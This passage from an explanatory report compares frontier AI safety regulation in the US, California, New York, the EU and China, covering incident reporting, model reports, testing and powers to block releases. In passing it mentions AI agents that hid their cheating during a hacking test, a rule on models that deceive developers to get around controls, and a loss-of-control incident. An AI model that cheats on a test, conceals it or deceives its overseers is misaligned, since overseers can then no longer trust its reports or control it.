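The bill does less to inform the public about overall danger. From January 2028, the Commerce official would send Congress an annual report with anonymous, combined information about serious incidents. The official would also receive summaries of the risks from companies' internal use, normally every three months, but these would stay confidential. The government would therefore hold much of the evidence needed to assess the whole field, but would have no duty to write an assessment. If the annual report showed that incidents had doubled, readers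 might not know whether models had become more dangerous or companies had become better at noticing problems.

The FRONTIER Act would also prevent states from adding their own rules on the same subjects. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and it had made no reported progress by early December.

### Other federal proposals

Senators Hawley and Blumenthal's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in September 2025, would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy and require developers of the most advanced systems to take part. A company that released such a system without taking part would face a fine of at least $1 million a day, but the bill would not require a good test result for release. The tests are meant partly to help Congress design permanent rules, so the bill combines a condition for releasing models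 with research into the danger they pose. It had not become law by December 2026.

Three other senators have been negotiating a bill that would give the government direct power to block certain models it judged unsafe. They are Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee Chair Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that companies could challenge a decision to block a model in federal court. The draft would also oblige developers to design products with the aim of preventing catastrophes, and it would override state AI laws. The negotiators disagreed about who should run the tests, and that choice would largely determine how the blocking power worked. They had published no text by mid-September, and Thune was still working on a bill in October.

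Maria Cantwell, the Commerce Committee's senior Democrat, is not part of those talks. She published a six-point framework on 7 October, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). Under it, the National Institute of Standards and Technology would set standards for frontier models, including open ones. Government and independent testers would test the models continuously, and auditors would check that companies met the standards. Developers would have to tell the public about risks and precautions. Her plan suits models that change every few weeks better than a single test before release would, but she has not decided what would happen to a company that failed. As of October, the framework was a set of principles without legislative text.

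Anthropic circulated its own draft bill confidentially in Congress until Politico published it on 16 October. According to The Next Web, evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model before defending the decision, whereas under Anthropic's draft the model could stay in use while officials went to court. In an emergency, this difference could matter more than how the standard is worded.

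The draft, which is still a company's proposal, would also override some state laws. 高 reported in August that Anthropic opposed overriding state laws unless Congress passed a law at least as strong. In October, Anthropic said it would rewrite the wording because it was not precise enough.

None of these proposals had become law by early December. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and members of the next Congress will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then.

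### California and New York

California has the most developed American AI safety law in force. SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework explaining how they identify dangerous abilities, protect unreleased models from theft and decide whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

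California officials do not judge whether the framework is good enough. A company could set a lax standard and meet it, although journalists and competitors could see that it had. When a company releases a new model, it must also publish a report, which informs the public about that model but does not certify it. Large developers must include summaries of their risk assessments and of any role outside testers played.

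SB 53 covers more than the models companies sell. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries, normally every three months, of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The public does not see these summaries. Companies must also report "critical safety incidents" to the office within 15 days, or tell the authorities within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger.

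Losing control of a model counts as an incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the attack on Hugging Face apparently injured nobody. A company must also report a model that deceives it to get around its controls, if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and happened outside a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI's agents hid their cheating during a hacking test, so lawyers could argue about whether that rule applied. The FRONTIER Act would remove the injury requirement and shorten the reporting deadline to 72 hours.

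New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The version the legislature first passed would have banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed the ban and brought the law much closer to California's, including in its rules on published frameworks and risks from internal use. Companies will have 72 hours to report a safety incident.

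New York will also have a dedicated office to oversee large developers within its Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks. This follows the company-level approach. The office can collect and publish information, but it has no power to approve a model.

California and New York both require official reports, but neither requires an assessment of the whole field. From January 2027, California's emergency office must publish an annual report of anonymous, combined information about the incidents it has reviewed. New York's office must also report annually, and can choose to compare developers and describe trends in its reports. These requirements are the closest American law comes to a duty to inform the public about overall danger. An annual count of incidents would miss a dangerous ability that nobody had yet misused.

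The state laws may not last in their present form. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors name California's and New York's laws, and SB-315 in Illinois, as examples of laws their bill is meant to replace.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act treats a general-purpose model as carrying "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. A developer can try to show that its model is an exception. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level, or of learning that it will. It must then test the model, reduce its risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025.

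A voluntary Code of Practice explains how developers can meet the requirements of the EU AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it, but Meta refused. The code's safety chapter asks developers to consider four dangers in particular: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control over a model; and harmful manipulation of people.

A developer that has signed the code must write a Safety and Security Model Report for each model and normally send it to the EU's AI Office before release. The report must describe the model, its tests and its safeguards, and explain why the developer considers the remaining risk acceptable. The developer usually needs outside evaluators too, unless it can show that the model is at least as safe as one already assessed or it cannot find qualified evaluators. The first exception is a form of the marginal-risk standard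 and could allow small increases in danger to add up. The code partly guards against this by requiring developers to update a report when its reasons for accepting the risk no longer hold, and at least every six months for their most capable models.

The model report is close to the dossier that a drug company submits, but the AI Office does not have to accept it before the developer releases the model. At this stage the office has less power than the FDA had in 1938. The EU's main powers apply after release and are closer to product recall than to product approval. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to test models itself, demand safeguards, restrict or withdraw a model that poses a serious risk, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

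Under the code, signatories must publish a summary of their model reports only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, so the AI Office may know a good deal that a model's users don't. A scientific panel can alert the office to dangers, but the Act does not require a regular public estimate of the combined danger from all models. Developers must send the model report when they put a model on the European market, so a company that uses a model only for its own research may never have to send one.

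### China's registration of AI services

China comes closest to product approval. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company has to complete a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China before offering a generative AI service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. This covers most public chatbots. The company applies through the agency's provincial office, and officials can ask for changes or decline to register the service. By the end of 2024 they had registered 302 services.

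The check covers 31 risks listed in the national technical standard, including content that undermines state power or socialist values, discrimination, breaches of business secrecy and violations of privacy. The company must prepare at least 2,000 test questions. Its assessors must sample at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. In a separate test, the model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should not answer.

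A model could therefore give 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000 and still pass. That standard may work for offensive content, where each bad answer does limited harm, but it would be useless for a failure that could kill thousands of people. Registration also has little to do with the abilities that worry AISI and METR, so a service could pass every content test and still run on a model that can break into company networks.

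The rules apply to services offered to the public in mainland China and exempt research that is not. Releasing parameters for download is not itself such a service, so the rules probably do little to control what someone abroad does with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Chinese users can see that a service has been approved, because services have to display their registration details and officials publish lists of registered services. But the lists don't include test results or any information about how dangerous AI development has become.

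### The regimes compared

Britain has no comparable law for frontier models. AISI still publishes more about the field as a whole than any official body above, but it does so under government policy, so a later government could end the reports without legislation.

| Regime | Subject of the judgement | Who judges | Who sees the result | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US order of 2 June and its framework | Hacking ability of closed models that developers volunteer | The NSA's director and other officials | The government, and developers and researchers where officials see fit | Nobody under the order; officials used export controls in June |
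| California, SB 53 | Catastrophic risks, including those from internal use | The developer; the attorney general enforces the rules | The public sees frameworks and model reports; a state office sees incidents and internal-use summaries | Nobody |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Much the same as in California | The developer, with oversight from a state office | The public sees frameworks and annual reports; the office sees incident reports | Nobody |
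| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Systemic risks of each large model | The developer, usually with outside evaluators; the Commission can check | The AI Office; the public sees a summary at most | The Commission, by restricting or withdrawing a model |
| China's registration rules | Content, data and safeguards of a public service | The company and the Cyberspace Administration | Officials; the public sees only that a service has registered | The Cyberspace Administration, before or after launch |
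| Britain's AISI | Abilities, behaviour and safeguards of models, and trends across them | AISI | Developers and the government; the public sees a selection | Nobody |
| FRONTIER Act (pending) | Developers' precautions, including for internal use | Auditors and licensed assessors | A Commerce official; the public sees model reports and edited audits | The Secretary of Commerce, in an emergency |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill (pending) | The most advanced AI systems | The Department of Energy | The department, developers and Congress | The law bans release by developers that don't take part |
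| Thune–Cruz–Klobuchar draft (no published text) | The most advanced models | Still in dispute | Unknown | The government, subject to challenge in court |
| Cantwell's framework (no bill text) | Frontier models, against federal standards | Government and independent testers, and auditors | The public would learn of risks and precautions | Undecided |
| Anthropic's draft (under revision) | Frontier models | Evaluators without a licence | Unclear | A court, at the government's request |
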